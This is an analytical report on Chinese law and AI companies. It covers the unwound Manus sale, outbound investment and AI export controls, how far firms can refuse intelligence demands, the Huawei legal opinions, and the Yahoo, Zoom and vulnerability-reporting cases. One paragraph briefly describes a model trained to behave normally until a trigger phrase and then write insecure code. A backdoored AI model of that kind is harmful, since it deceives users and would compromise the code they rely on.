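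Export control law is another possible basis for the order. Three of Reuters' sources said the authorities had also opened investigations into whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. But the planning agency gave the order, and technology exports are mainly the commerce ministry's responsibility.

The legal basis for the exit ban is harder to identify in the published law. The authorities reportedly imposed the ban six months before Order No. 841 took effect, so they cannot have relied on the order's new technology ground. The 2013 law would have given them enough authority, but nobody has published a decision under it. It is also unclear whether the ban is still in force.

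Manus had done most of what a lawyer would suggest to a founder trying to escape Chinese jurisdiction. Its headquarters, parent company and buyer were all outside China. But its chief executive was in China in March, which may have mattered as much as any statute. The planning agency would have found it much harder to enforce its order if the company's founders, staff and code had all left China permanently.

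By the time of the order, Meta had controlled the company for months. It could return the shares, but its engineers would still know what they had learned about how the product worked. Unwinding the sale did more to discourage other founders from similar deals than to recover the technology.

### Closing the route abroad

Some of those next founders now face a stricter law. On June 1, 2026, Premier Li Qiang issued a 34-article regulation on outbound investment, according to China Daily's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026). It took effect on July 1, too late to have applied to Manus.

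Lawyers at Han Kun describe the new outbound investment regulation as the State Council's first to cover the whole subject. Chinese investors going abroad previously dealt mainly with separate rules from the planning agency and the commerce ministry. The regulation ranks above those rules and covers resident individuals as well as companies and other organisations. Outbound investment includes any use of assets, rights, loans or guarantees to gain ownership, control or management of a foreign business, directly or indirectly.

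Suppose three engineers in Beijing want to turn their start-up into a Singaporean company before raising money from American funds. They would usually set up a holding company in Singapore, take shares in it, and move the intellectual property and some of the team there. Under the older rules, they might have argued that individuals who put hardly any money into an empty company were not making a regulated investment. That argument looks weak under the new regulation, because its definition of investment is close to describing what they would do, which is gain control of a foreign company in exchange for rights (which could include rights over software). Detailed rules for individuals are still to come.

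According to Han Kun's longer commentary, the regulation also creates a security review for outbound investment, controls what companies transfer abroad along with the money, and increases penalties. The planning agency could therefore stop a company like Manus when it first tried to move, instead of waiting until an American buyer had paid for it.

These powers do not force a private lab to accept state shareholders or managers. Alibaba and Moonshot can still open offices abroad, and most routine investments should go through. But the state now has a say over whether a Chinese AI company can become a foreign one. This power is narrower than ownership, but it covers the decision that would do most to free a lab from compelled assistance.

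### From limiting access to limiting transfer

In June and early July 2026, the commerce ministry led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced AI models, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The possible limits covered open and closed models, including some unreleased ones, though they might apply only to future models.

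One of the sources said officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* describes a proposal to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from producing advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. The talks were evidently still going on later that month, when the *Financial Times* reported on them, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

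The published proposal was milder than this suggested. On October 16, the commerce and science ministries released a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. China had added content recommendation technology to the catalogue's restricted list in August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok.

The commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), proposes 40 additions. Of these, 23 concern AI and cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26.

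The prohibited technologies include methods of using AI to generate and mutate malicious code. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), they also include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. A lab that trained a model on such data for the army could therefore not export the model's core technology. Like the secrecy rules, the ban gives founders a reason to keep such work separate from their main models.

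AI-assisted discovery of software flaws is on the restricted list. Any strong general-purpose model can now do some of this, so if the ministries define the technology broadly, the restriction could cover every leading Chinese model. The commerce ministry says the list is narrow and most AI technology will remain free to export.

For large models, the ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Xinhua published its spokesperson's answers on how this would work:

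| What the lab does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through an API, app, website or online software service | Not a controlled export |
| Offers a lightweight version that runs on users' devices | Not a controlled export |
| Installs it on the lab's own cloud abroad | Controlled, but an automatic licence can apply |
| Installs it elsewhere abroad, such as on a foreign customer's servers | Controlled |
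| Publishes the technology as open source | Controlled, but an automatic licence can apply |

An API is a connection through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. An automatic licence is supposed to let an exporter go ahead almost as soon as it has filed the paperwork. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open release or academic papers. Automatic licences presumably don't cover prohibited technologies, since those can't be licensed at all.

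In June, the American government had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, even though the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. The Chinese draft would not restrict that kind of use. Chinese labs earn money from foreign users, and the commerce ministry has little reason to cut them off when the technology itself stays in China.

The simplest way for a lab to avoid the draft's controls is to run a restricted model in China and let foreigners use it online. Foreign customers may not like this, because the police and state security can easily obtain prompts that arrive on servers in China under the Data Security Law. A German company that wanted to keep its prompts on its own machines would need the lab to export the model, and the lab might then need a licence. Nothing suggests that the ministry designed the draft to bring foreign prompts to China.

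### Registration and open release

The catalogue is still a draft, but interim rules already apply. Since October 16, anyone exporting one of the 40 listed technologies has had to register with the commerce ministry first. This includes exports that had begun but not finished by that date. The requirement will last until the final catalogue takes effect.

Exporters must register if they transfer ownership of the technology abroad or license it for use there. They must also register if a foreign owner or controller is to replace the technology's Chinese one, which closely matches the sale of a company like Manus. Exporters must state on the form who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what price, so the ministry will learn of the next such deal before it closes.

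The ministry's spokesperson said that registration would help it understand demand for technology exports and guard against risks, and cited Articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law as the legal basis. The announcement does not describe registration as a licence or set out a procedure for refusing it. But the ministry can require registration in other situations by notice, and officials could argue that a lab that failed to register had broken the rules on technology trade. That kind of violation can lead to an exit ban for the engineers responsible.

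On October 22, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster posted that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for overseas use. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) relays the post and calls this an approval. "Registration" is the safer word, since the October 16 announcement does not create an approval step. The account probably wanted to reassure foreign developers, who had reason to wonder whether Chinese labs would continue to release open-weight models. The account is not an independent source, but the labs would have had little reason to leave a false claim uncorrected.

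No final version of the catalogue appears to have come out by early December. On November 2, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed, and the public could comment until November 15. The ministries could still narrow the list, drop the automatic licence for open release or add conditions to that licence.

Officials cannot recall models that labs have already published. People around the world have copies of DeepSeek's V3 and can keep running and modifying them whatever the commerce ministry decides, and the draft doesn't try to stop them. So far the state has let labs keep releasing new weights, provided they register. If officials want to keep a particular model in China, they will have to step in before the lab uploads it.

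## Whether a firm can refuse a demand

A lab that can't easily leave China can still refuse an officer's demand. The statutory penalties for refusing are smaller than most foreign accounts of these laws suggest. But managers also have to fear consequences that aren't written in the statutes, and these are probably the greater threat.

### From the demand to the courtroom

Suppose the Hangzhou state security bureau asks a private lab for a year of conversations from 4,000 users. It also wants a permanent connection to the lab's servers so it won't have to ask again. The lab's manager would prefer to refuse both requests.

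The manager can start by asking which law the officers are relying on, because the required paperwork ranges from the bureau chief's approval under the Counter-espionage Law to none under Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law. In either case, the firm has no general right to learn the reasons for the request.

Asking for documents is still worthwhile, because the Personal Information Protection Law gives the manager a good legal reason to insist on them. The law lets a company hand over user data without consent when a legal duty requires it, but a company that hands data over without a legal basis risks a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue. Officers in a hurry might accept a shorter list of users rather than go back for better documents. This is probably the firm's best chance to narrow the demand, but the bureau can write the documents itself, and once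 it produces them the firm can no longer use this argument.

A firm can also make a formal complaint. Article 27 of the Intelligence Law lets any person or organisation complain about intelligence agencies that exceed or abuse their powers. Whoever receives the complaint must investigate promptly and report the result, and nobody may retaliate. The Chinese verb in the article, *konggao* (控告), means accusing an official before an authority, which does not by itself open a court case, although the machine translation of the National People's Congress text says "report or sue". The article doesn't name the authority, and Tanner thought firms might be able to complain only to the agencies themselves. Article 52 of the revised Counter-espionage Law is more specific and lets people complain to a higher state security organ, the supervisory bodies that investigate officials, or the prosecutors.

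A complaint might well succeed against an officer who wanted a business rival's chats for a friend, because the ministry has its own reasons to punish that. But it is a poor way to argue that a demand covering 4,000 users is too broad, and no article requires the bureau to wait until the complaint is decided.

China's Administrative Litigation Law allows a company to sue an agency that unlawfully requires it to perform a duty. But under a 2018 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, courts do not accept suits over actions that the police and state security organs take under the express authority of the Criminal Procedure Law. A police or state security bureau could therefore avoid much of this court review by opening a criminal case.

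A firm could refuse the demand, wait for a penalty and challenge that. Article 68 of the Counter-espionage Law gives it 60 days to ask for an administrative review of the penalty, and then 15 days to sue if it loses. In the meantime the demand normally stands, because an administrative lawsuit does not automatically suspend the act it challenges. A court may order a suspension if enforcement would cause irreparable loss and a pause would not harm national or public interests. The first condition is easy to argue, because nobody can take back chat logs once the Ministry of State Security has read them. The second is harder to argue, because a judge would have to find that delaying the ministry does not harm the national interest, and the same Party commission coordinates the courts and the ministry.

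An anonymous partner at a Chinese law firm said that "China does not have such a litigation path" (Yang, 2019, *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, *Financial Times*). A spokesperson for Zhong Lun responded that such disputes are rare, so the lack of a published precedent is normal. That may be true, but a firm still has no precedent to cite. Tanner pointed out that American firms can and do sue over comparable demands, including the secrecy orders attached to them.

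The manager may also want to warn the 4,000 users, but the Intelligence Law's secrecy duty almost certainly forbids this. The Personal Information Protection Law also excuses a company from notifying people when another law requires confidentiality. Even talking to a lawyer is awkward, and Tanner wondered how hard Chinese lawyers could push back, since rules from 2016 punish them for statements or actions that officials consider a threat to national security.

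### The written penalties

The penalties below come from the texts of the three laws. The wording for the Data Security Law follows DigiChina's translation of the final text, *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021).

| Conduct | Provision | Penalty for a firm | Penalty for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstructing lawful intelligence work | Intelligence Law, Article 28 | None specified | Discipline by the employer, a warning, or up to 15 days' detention; prosecution if it is a crime |
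| Leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work | Intelligence Law, Article 29 | None specified | The same |
| Refusing a data request from the police or state security | Data Security Law, Article 48 | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for those directly responsible |
| Giving data to a foreign court or police force without approval | Data Security Law, Article 48 | Up to 1 million yuan; in serious cases up to 5 million and loss of licences | Up to 100,000 yuan; in serious cases up to 500,000 |
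| Refusing data in a counter-espionage case | Counter-espionage Law, Article 59 | Data Security Law fines, which state security imposes | The same fines |
| Failing to give the support that telecom and internet firms owe | Counter-espionage Law, Article 58 | Order to correct, warning or public criticism, then penalties under other laws | None specified |
| Deliberately obstructing state security, or knowingly withholding evidence of a spying crime | Counter-espionage Law, Article 60 | None specified | A warning or up to 10 days' detention, and up to 30,000 yuan; prosecution if it is a crime |

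Fines alone could not force any of the leading labs to hand over data. The largest fine for refusing is 500,000 yuan, or about $73,000. Alibaba, which reported revenue of 996 billion yuan for the year to March 2025, takes in 500,000 yuan roughly every 16 seconds. Even for Zhipu, a far smaller company, the fine would have been less than 0.2% of its 2024 revenue, which its share prospectus puts at 312 million yuan. Article 48 sets no daily penalty and does not let officials suspend a firm's business for refusing.

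The same article allows fines ten times larger for giving data to foreign authorities. The drafters evidently worried more about data leaving China than about firms refusing police demands, perhaps because they expected few firms to refuse.

Detention is a much more serious threat than the fines, but the law is vague about who risks it. The Intelligence Law punishes people who "obstruct" intelligence agencies but does not define the word, and Tanner noted that it does not separate obstruction from a mere failure to help. A lawyer could argue that a manager who declines to help but does not interfere has not obstructed anyone. When the legislature wanted to punish firms for refusing to cooperate, it did so explicitly in the 2021 Data Security Law, and the Intelligence Law has no such wording.

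The argument gets weaker the longer the manager refuses. A fine under Article 48 comes with an order to correct the violation, and ignoring that order begins to look obstructive even to a sympathetic reader. Under Article 277 of the Criminal Law, deliberately obstructing the police or state security in a national security task can bring up to three years in prison if the consequences are serious, even without violence. The officers who made the demand would be the first to judge whether the consequences were serious.

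The table also shows that refusing to hand over the chat logs brings a fine, while revealing a secret intelligence request can bring detention. A manager who objects is therefore safer refusing quietly than complying and telling the users.

### Pressure from elsewhere

Most managers would comply before they even considered Article 48, because a lab depends on the state in many ways that have no formal connection with intelligence work. Officials can use that dependence to put pressure on the lab without mentioning the demand.

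Licences are the most obvious way to put pressure on a firm, since a public chatbot needs the CAC's permission. Article 69 of the Cybersecurity Law, in CSET's translation, lets regulators close the apps and revoke the licences of a network operator that fails to stop banned information. In the worst cases, they can also fine it up to 10 million yuan. Every popular chatbot lets some banned information through, so an inspector looking for a violation will probably find a real one.

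An investigation can harm a firm far more than the penalty for refusing a data request. DiDi's 2022 fine was about 16,000 times the maximum fine for such a refusal, and app stores had to remove its main app for about 18 months. Nobody has shown that DiDi had refused an intelligence demand, but founders could see from the case how severely a regulator can punish a large private company where the rules are loose.

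Officials can also influence firms less openly, through money. City governments and state-owned enterprises buy a lot of AI services, and they can drop a lab without explaining why. The American telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, treated subsidies and cheap state credit as a source of leverage over the telecoms company Huawei. The commission's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020) noted that Huawei denied receiving "vast" subsidies but had not disclosed enough for anyone to check.

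Party committees inside firms are harder to assess. Huawei played down its own committee to the FCC, saying that every company in China must have one, including foreign-owned companies. The FCC replied that a Chinese-headquartered company would be more exposed to Party pressure than a foreign company's local branch. That is plausible, though the claim in the outside analysis it quoted was only that the Party means to use the committees for influence "in at least some instances". In *Huawei*, an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, Hawes takes nearly the opposite view, that private firms have largely co-opted their committees to serve commercial interests.

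Both can be true of the same committee. If the founder's own head of personnel runs it, it will probably spend most of its time on training sessions and staff morale. But it still gives officials a standing channel to the company's leadership, through someone who owes obedience to the Party. It is more useful for letting the founder know what officials want, before anyone has to write it down, than for forcing the founder to act.

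Managers also face personal risk. In February 2023, Bao Fan, one of China's best-known technology bankers, disappeared, and his company later said he was cooperating with an investigation. Nothing connects his case to an intelligence demand. But a founder who can lose the right to travel, or disappear for months with little official explanation, is unlikely to decide how to respond to a request from the Ministry of State Security by comparing fines.

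There is no public case of a regulator punishing a firm for refusing to help an intelligence agency. Yang also found no firm that had openly resisted Beijing over such a request, other than by leaving the country. Public evidence can't show whether the pressure is so effective that no firm refuses, or whether firms and officials settle most disagreements privately, sometimes in the firm's favor.

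An agency may not need the manager's consent. The US House intelligence committee wrote in a 2012 report, quoted by the FCC, that Chinese services "need only recruit working-level technicians or managers". If the lab's leadership refuses the permanent connection, the bureau can try to recruit an engineer who has the passwords.

### The Huawei opinions

Huawei has argued in more detail than any other Chinese company that the law does not compel it to spy. In 2018 the FCC proposed to stop carriers from spending federal subsidies on equipment from suppliers it considered a security risk. Huawei commissioned a 37-page opinion from the law firm Zhong Lun and filed it with the FCC that May.

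Yang set out the opinion's four main claims:

- No law lets the authorities demand a backdoor, meaning a hidden way into a system, so Huawei has no duty to install one.
- Intelligence officers cannot make a company act against its lawful interests.
- The Intelligence Law does not extend to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad.
- Agencies may demand help with counter-espionage and counter-terrorism only for clear and specific goals.

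The first claim is the strongest. None of the main security statutes mentions backdoors, and Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids providers of network products and services to install malicious programs. A lawyer could fairly argue that a hidden listening tool is malicious no matter who asks for it. But the law doesn't define "malicious", and an agency is unlikely to accept that its own tool is malicious. Lester Ross, a partner at WilmerHale in Beijing, called Zhong Lun's argument "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate with intelligence work. Wang Congwei, a partner at a Chinese firm, said that Huawei could not refuse.

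Huawei told the British parliament in January 2019 that the London firm Clifford Chance had reviewed Zhong Lun's opinion. Clifford Chance considered the analysis sound but noted that it "is not authorised to advise on PRC law". According to *Lawfare by proxy*, a critical account by the Czech research group Sinopsis, Clifford Chance also warned readers not to treat its review as a legal opinion on how Chinese law applies. Huawei's publicity in Poland nevertheless counted the review among "independent legal opinions". A foreign government can use the review as evidence that Zhong Lun's reasoning is coherent, but not that its account of Chinese law is right.

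Sinopsis also objected that one of the lawyers who wrote the opinion was a Party member who had been officially commended as outstanding. That proves little, because the Party has around 100 million members. The better objection is that a Beijing lawyer would have risked their career by telling an American regulator that the state could force Huawei to spy, so the opinion's conclusion would have been the same whether or not it was true.

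Jacques deLisle, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, submitted a separate statement. Donald Clarke of George Washington University, an opponent, described it as largely supporting Huawei and hoped that description was fair. As an American professor, deLisle had much less to fear from Beijing, so his support probably deserves more weight than a second Chinese opinion would.

Clarke published a reply to Zhong Lun's opinion in March 2019. *Huawei* (2019), a blog post that reprints Clarke's announcement of the reply, summarises two objections. The first is that the opinion dealt with what the central government may demand, while Chinese law leaves open what provincial and local governments might ask for. The second, more fundamental objection is that law does not constrain the Chinese state. Clarke said the pressures it can apply to a company are "not at all limited to criminal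 prosecution".

In *US Legal Expert*, an article on the technology site Wccftech, Clarke told Reynolds that Zhong Lun and Clifford Chance were both wrong to assume that China has independent courts. Clarke called Chinese courts "an arm of the state" and said the Party openly rejects any institution outside its leadership. Like Mannheimer Swartling, Clarke thought the authorities could reach a subsidiary abroad through its Chinese parent. Clarke's argument does not depend on a statute that orders backdoors, so it would stand even if Huawei were right about every article of law it cites.

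That November, Huawei filed a commissioned rebuttal, which called Clarke's interpretation "misguided, and unsupported by evidence". The rebuttal argued that Huawei could sue under China's administrative litigation law if an agency forced it to install spyware, and pointed to a public database with millions of cases in which companies had sought relief from official acts. Those cases show that Chinese firms sue officials, but suing a local planning office over a permit is very different from suing the MSS. Reynolds mentions no example from the rebuttal of a company suing the MSS.

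A few weeks later, Huawei gave an example of what such a case might look like when it asked a US federal appeals court to suspend an FCC order against it, complaining of a lack of due process. Caixin Global's *Huawei sues US telecoms regulator over sales ban* (2019) reported that Alan Fan, a Huawei vice-president, repeated at the announcement that no Chinese law required backdoors.

The FCC made its final decision in June 2020 and cut Huawei off from the subsidies. It found the Intelligence Law broad enough to compel Huawei's help, but said it would have seen a serious risk even on a reading more favorable to Huawei. It had little confidence in Chinese courts, and quoted the country's chief justice on the need to resist Western ideas such as judicial independence. It also noted that Huawei's own expert on Chinese law had conceded that his opinion did not account for political realities. Jerome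 Cohen, a leading American scholar of Chinese law, had said that there was "no way Huawei can resist any order" from the government or the Party.

The FCC was not neutral, because it gave special weight to the views of the US executive branch, which wanted Huawei excluded. *Huawei and U.S. Law*, a later report by Mulligan and Linebaugh for the US Congress, noted that outside analysts did not agree on whether Huawei's products were a threat.

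FDD (2025), a comment to the FCC from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, later went much further and described the law as "effectively eliminating the legal distinction between corporates and the state". That is wrong as a description of the statutes, under which firms can complain about intelligence agencies, be compensated for losses and be fined for refusing demands. These provisions would make no sense if firms and the state were legally the same. A further comment, FDD (2026), argued that even American firms with staff in China can face coercion, which fits Clarke's argument better than it fits the claim about legal distinctions.

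Zhong Lun was probably right that no published statute expressly lets an agency order a backdoor, though Article 14 of the Intelligence Law is vague enough for an agency to try. Clarke was right that customers need to know whether Huawei could refuse if the state insisted. The weakness of Clarke's argument is that it applies to every company in China and covers only what the state could do, not how often it does so or how much economic damage it would accept. A backdoor that foreigners discovered could ruin a major exporter, and officials in Beijing know that.

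The same dispute could easily arise over AI. A developer can train a model to behave normally until its input contains a particular phrase, and then to write insecure code. No Chinese statute expressly requires a lab to build such a model for the MSS, and a lab's lawyers could produce an opinion much like Zhong Lun's. A foreign bank deciding whether to use the model would learn very little from that opinion.

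### What the laws add

Carlsson goes further than most critics of the Intelligence Law, arguing that people find it so hard to refuse demands because of basic power relations and custom, not because of the law. In Carlsson's view, the law made no practical difference to Chinese citizens because it confirmed an existing practice.

The fines for refusing are too small to explain why a large firm would comply, and the state made such demands long before the National Intelligence Law existed. *Huawei and Chinese Surveillance* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a passage from the book *House of Huawei* in which Wan Runnan, who founded the computer company Stone Group, recalls a dinner in the late 1980s. Local officials had invited him, and they told him that the Ministry of State Security (MSS) would place its people in the company. Sinopsis also describes the law as codifying common practice.

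Clear legal authority makes more difference to officials with little power of their own. A minister who wants something badly enough doesn't need a statute, but most requests probably come from junior officers who want something fairly minor. Before 2017, such an officer might have needed a senior colleague to telephone a company to get its attention. Now the officer can cite an article of the National Intelligence Law.

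The laws also give managers an excuse to cooperate. A chief executive who hands over customers' data has to answer to a board, investors and perhaps a foreign partner, and can defend the decision much more easily by citing a legal duty than by saying that a ministry official asked. Article 35 of the Data Security Law provides the legal basis that the Personal Information Protection Law requires, so managers no longer have to choose between annoying the ministry and breaking the privacy rules. This probably increases cooperation, because some managers who would have stalled no longer have a reason to.

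Routine also makes it easy for a bureau to ask for more. Once the bureau has a standard form and a lab has an employee whose job is to process it, each further request takes both sides very little effort.

Repealing the Intelligence Law alone would therefore change little inside China. The Counter-espionage Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law would still require firms to help, and the CAC would still control the licences. Even if the legislature repealed every duty to assist, the MSS could probably still get what it most wanted from a lab. It would lose some less important things, because junior officers would have less law to cite and a reluctant manager could more easily say that the privacy law forbade handing them over.

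Repealing Article 7 would have a more visible effect abroad than in China. Sinopsis observed that the Party lost its plausible deniability by putting the duty in writing, because a foreign government could point to the article instead of explaining how Chinese politics works or revealing classified evidence. Without it, Chinese labs could more easily reassure foreign customers, even though the MSS could still put nearly as much pressure on the labs.

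## Recorded cases of cooperation and what foreign courts and regulators found

Foreign courts and regulators have had to decide on little public evidence how far to trust Chinese companies. Much of what commentators cite as proof that Chinese firms help the intelligence services is an official's claim or an interpretation of the statutes.

The best evidence would be an order in which a named agency cites a named law and tells a named firm what to do. Help that the firm admits, or that documents establish, is nearly as good, even if outsiders do not know what legal basis the officers gave. An official's allegation without evidence is much weaker, especially when the official's government wants the company out of its market. A finding by a court or regulator that Chinese law creates a risk may be correct, but it is not evidence that any agency has made a demand.

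Only one of the well-known cases includes a confirmed order, and it dates from 2004.

### Yahoo and Shi Tao

Late on April 20, 2004, Shi Tao, a journalist in Hunan, used a Yahoo account to send notes on a top-secret Party document to a recipient abroad. *The Disclosure of Email Subscriber's Personal Data by Email Service Provider* (2007), a report by Hong Kong's Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data, gives the fullest account of how state security traced the message. It relies mostly on what Yahoo told the regulator.

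State security officers emailed Yahoo's Chinese business to ask who held the account. Its lawyers replied that they needed a formal order. On April 22, the Beijing State Security Bureau delivered one by hand, with its official seal. The order cited Article 45 of the Criminal Procedure Law, which then obliged people and organisations to supply evidence, and listed the suspected offence as "illegal disclosure of state secrets overseas". The lawyers decided the order was valid, and customer service staff retrieved the data. On or about the same day, Yahoo handed over the user's registration details, log-in records and some of the emails. The bureau later asked for more data, and Yahoo provided it.

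In April 2005, a court in Changsha sentenced Shi to ten years in prison. Its verdict listed the log-in information from Yahoo and Shi's written confession among the evidence.

Yahoo's general counsel told the US Congress in February 2006 that Yahoo China had known nothing about the nature of the investigation. In July 2007 the Dui Hua Foundation, a human rights group in San Francisco, published what appears to be the order for the account's data. The order named the suspected crime, which is hard to reconcile with the general counsel's statement. It asked for two months of the account's emails as well as the log-in records.

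The Hong Kong regulator never saw the order. Yahoo withheld it because its Chinese lawyers thought it might be a state secret and advised that a firm should treat any doubtful document as one. The regulator consulted two experts on Chinese law, who agreed that Yahoo had a duty to supply the data but disagreed about whether refusing would have been criminal obstruction under Article 277 of the Criminal Law. This uncertainty has existed for at least two decades, and a lab's manager would still face it today.

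The regulator concluded that Chinese law had compelled the disclosure and that Yahoo's Hong Kong company had not broken Hong Kong's privacy law. Shi appealed and lost. In *Shi Tao v Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data* (2007), the Administrative Appeals Board disagreed with part of the regulator's reasoning, because a company still controls data that it hands over under compulsion. But the board held that Shi had agreed to the disclosure by accepting terms of service that allowed disclosure "in accordance with legal procedure".

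The case predates the National Intelligence Law by 13 years. A state security bureau could already use ordinary criminal procedure to get a user's emails from a foreign-owned company in less than two days. This supports Carlsson's view that the 2017 law confirmed an existing practice. But the bureau asked only for data from one account in one criminal case, which is a much smaller demand than asking a firm's engineers to build something.

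### Zoom's contact for the authorities

The best-documented case after 2017 involves the American video company Zoom. In September 2019, the Chinese government blocked Zoom's service without warning. According to Zoom's *Our Perspective on the DOJ Complaint* (2020), the authorities wanted the company to confirm that it would obey Chinese law, move Chinese users' data to China and name an employee to handle law enforcement requests. Zoom's chief executive met officials in China that October, and the company gave them a "rectification plan". The authorities restored the service on November 17.

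CyberScoop reported that the plan committed Zoom to monitoring users' communications for unacceptable political views, including discussion of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Zoom says it never carried out parts of the plan, such as working with a Chinese partner on technology to analyse the content of meetings hosted in China.

The employee Zoom appointed was Xinjiang Jin, also known as Julien Jin. In December 2020, American prosecutors charged him with conspiring to harass people in the United States and to transfer their identifying information. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings*, Jin and others shut down at least four online meetings that commemorated the massacre, most of them organised in the United States. Accomplices allegedly opened accounts in dissidents' names and planted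 fake evidence of terrorism and child abuse, which Jin then showed to Zoom's American executives to justify ending the meetings. Jin also allegedly gave the authorities names, email addresses and IP addresses of users outside China, and police visited the Chinese relatives of one participant.

An amended complaint followed in April 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Chinese Government Officials Charged* lists six police officers and two CAC officials among the new defendants. It says the campaign began in 2018, more than a year before Zoom made Jin its official contact. The shutdown therefore can't explain the whole campaign. None of the defendants is in American custody, so no court has tested the charges.

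Zoom has, however, admitted part of what the prosecutors describe. Its own investigation found that Jin had acted to end meetings, some with hosts outside China, and had shared or directed the sharing of "a limited amount" of user data with the Chinese authorities. Zoom said fewer than ten users outside China were affected.

The Zoom case is weaker evidence of cooperation with the Ministry of State Security (MSS). Axios' *U.S. charges against Zoom executive highlight tech's China problem* (2020) reported that the first complaint showed Jin sending American users' data directly to the MSS. The Justice Department also described Jin as Zoom's liaison with Chinese intelligence services as well as the police. But all the officials it later charged work for the police or the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

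The department's announcements also do not mention the National Intelligence Law. Zoom describes demands on real names and local data storage, which are closer to the Cybersecurity Law, and the Chinese authorities applied pressure by switching off a service that Zoom's multinational customers needed. Human Rights Watch's *How Zoom Violated its Own Terms of Service* (2020) put much of the blame on Zoom, accusing it of giving in to keep its access to the Chinese market. A chatbot company that needs the CAC's permission to operate is in a weaker position than Zoom was, because Zoom could have left China and kept most of its business.

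### The duty to report software flaws

A standing duty on all firms leaves more traces than a secret request to one of them. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry), the CAC and the police jointly issued a rule that, since September 1, 2021, has required makers of network products to report security flaws in those products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. Spies can use an unfixed flaw to break into any system that runs the affected software.

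Foreign accounts often describe the rule as binding anyone who finds a flaw. Its text is narrower. In a table for clients of the law firm Han Kun, Duan and Xie, in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, separate the duties like this:

| Who | Must report to the ministry within two days? | Other main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of network products, both hardware and software | Yes, for flaws in their own products | Fix the flaw, warn users, and tell the supplier if the flaw is in a bought-in component |
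| Network operators | No | Fix flaws in their own systems |
| Researchers and platforms that find, collect or publish flaws | No | Don't publish before a fix without official agreement, and don't give undisclosed details to foreigners other than the maker |
| Everyone else | No, only "encouraged" to | Don't exploit flaws, or illegally collect, sell or publish them |

A maker that refuses to comply can be fined up to 500,000 yuan. *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products*, a summary by the Spanish law firm Garrigues, also places the two-day duty on suppliers. HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* quotes Article 6 as only encouraging others. A guide by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, lists the rule among China's current cybersecurity provisions.

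The rule treats flaws the same way whether a person or an AI model finds them. The duty to report depends on whose product has the flaw. If a lab's model finds a flaw in the lab's own chatbot, the lab has two days to report it. If the model finds one in a free component that the chatbot relies on, the lab must tell the component's maker, and probably the ministry too, because its own product now has the flaw. But if the model finds a flaw in a foreign company's operating system that is unrelated to the lab's products, the text does not require the lab to tell the Chinese government. The lab may tell the foreign company, but not any other foreigner.

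*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the main study of the rule, reads it more broadly. It says that firms must also report flaws in products they *use*, and that researchers "seem" to have to report flaws in other companies' code. For the second claim it cites what happened to Alibaba Cloud.

In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in an enormous amount of software. The company followed normal practice and told the Apache Software Foundation, the American charity that maintains Log4j, but did not promptly tell the industry ministry. The ministry learned of the flaw from someone else about two weeks later. In December, it suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information on cyber threats. Alibaba Cloud said that it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was, and promised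 to do better.

The suspension looks like a punishment for breaking the two-day rule, although Alibaba Cloud did not make Log4j. The ministry may have reasoned that the rule applied because Alibaba's own products contained the tool. Or it may have expected more from a partner than the rule requires of everyone. The second explanation fits the penalty better, since losing a partnership is not among the sanctions that Duan and Xie list. The suspension therefore doesn't prove that every finder must report. Still, given what happened to Alibaba Cloud, a lab whose model found a similar vulnerability would be unwise to rely on the word "encouraged".

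### Whether the flaws reach the MSS

Cary and Del Rosso used regulations, the databases' websites and their lists of member companies to trace how the MSS could get the reports, although the rule does not mention it as a recipient. The industry ministry must pass reports to the police and to CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC runs its own database and gives certain partner organisations access to reports. Those partners include the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau and Beijing Topsec, a contractor for the Chinese military that has been linked to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem.

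In an interview with The Record, Cary compared this to making American companies report flaws to CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, and then telling the CIA and the National Security Agency to partner with CISA on the database.

Voluntary reports have an even shorter route to the MSS. Duan and Xie list four official platforms where the rule encourages people to report flaws, and one belongs to the China Information Security Assessment Center, which researchers attribute to the MSS.

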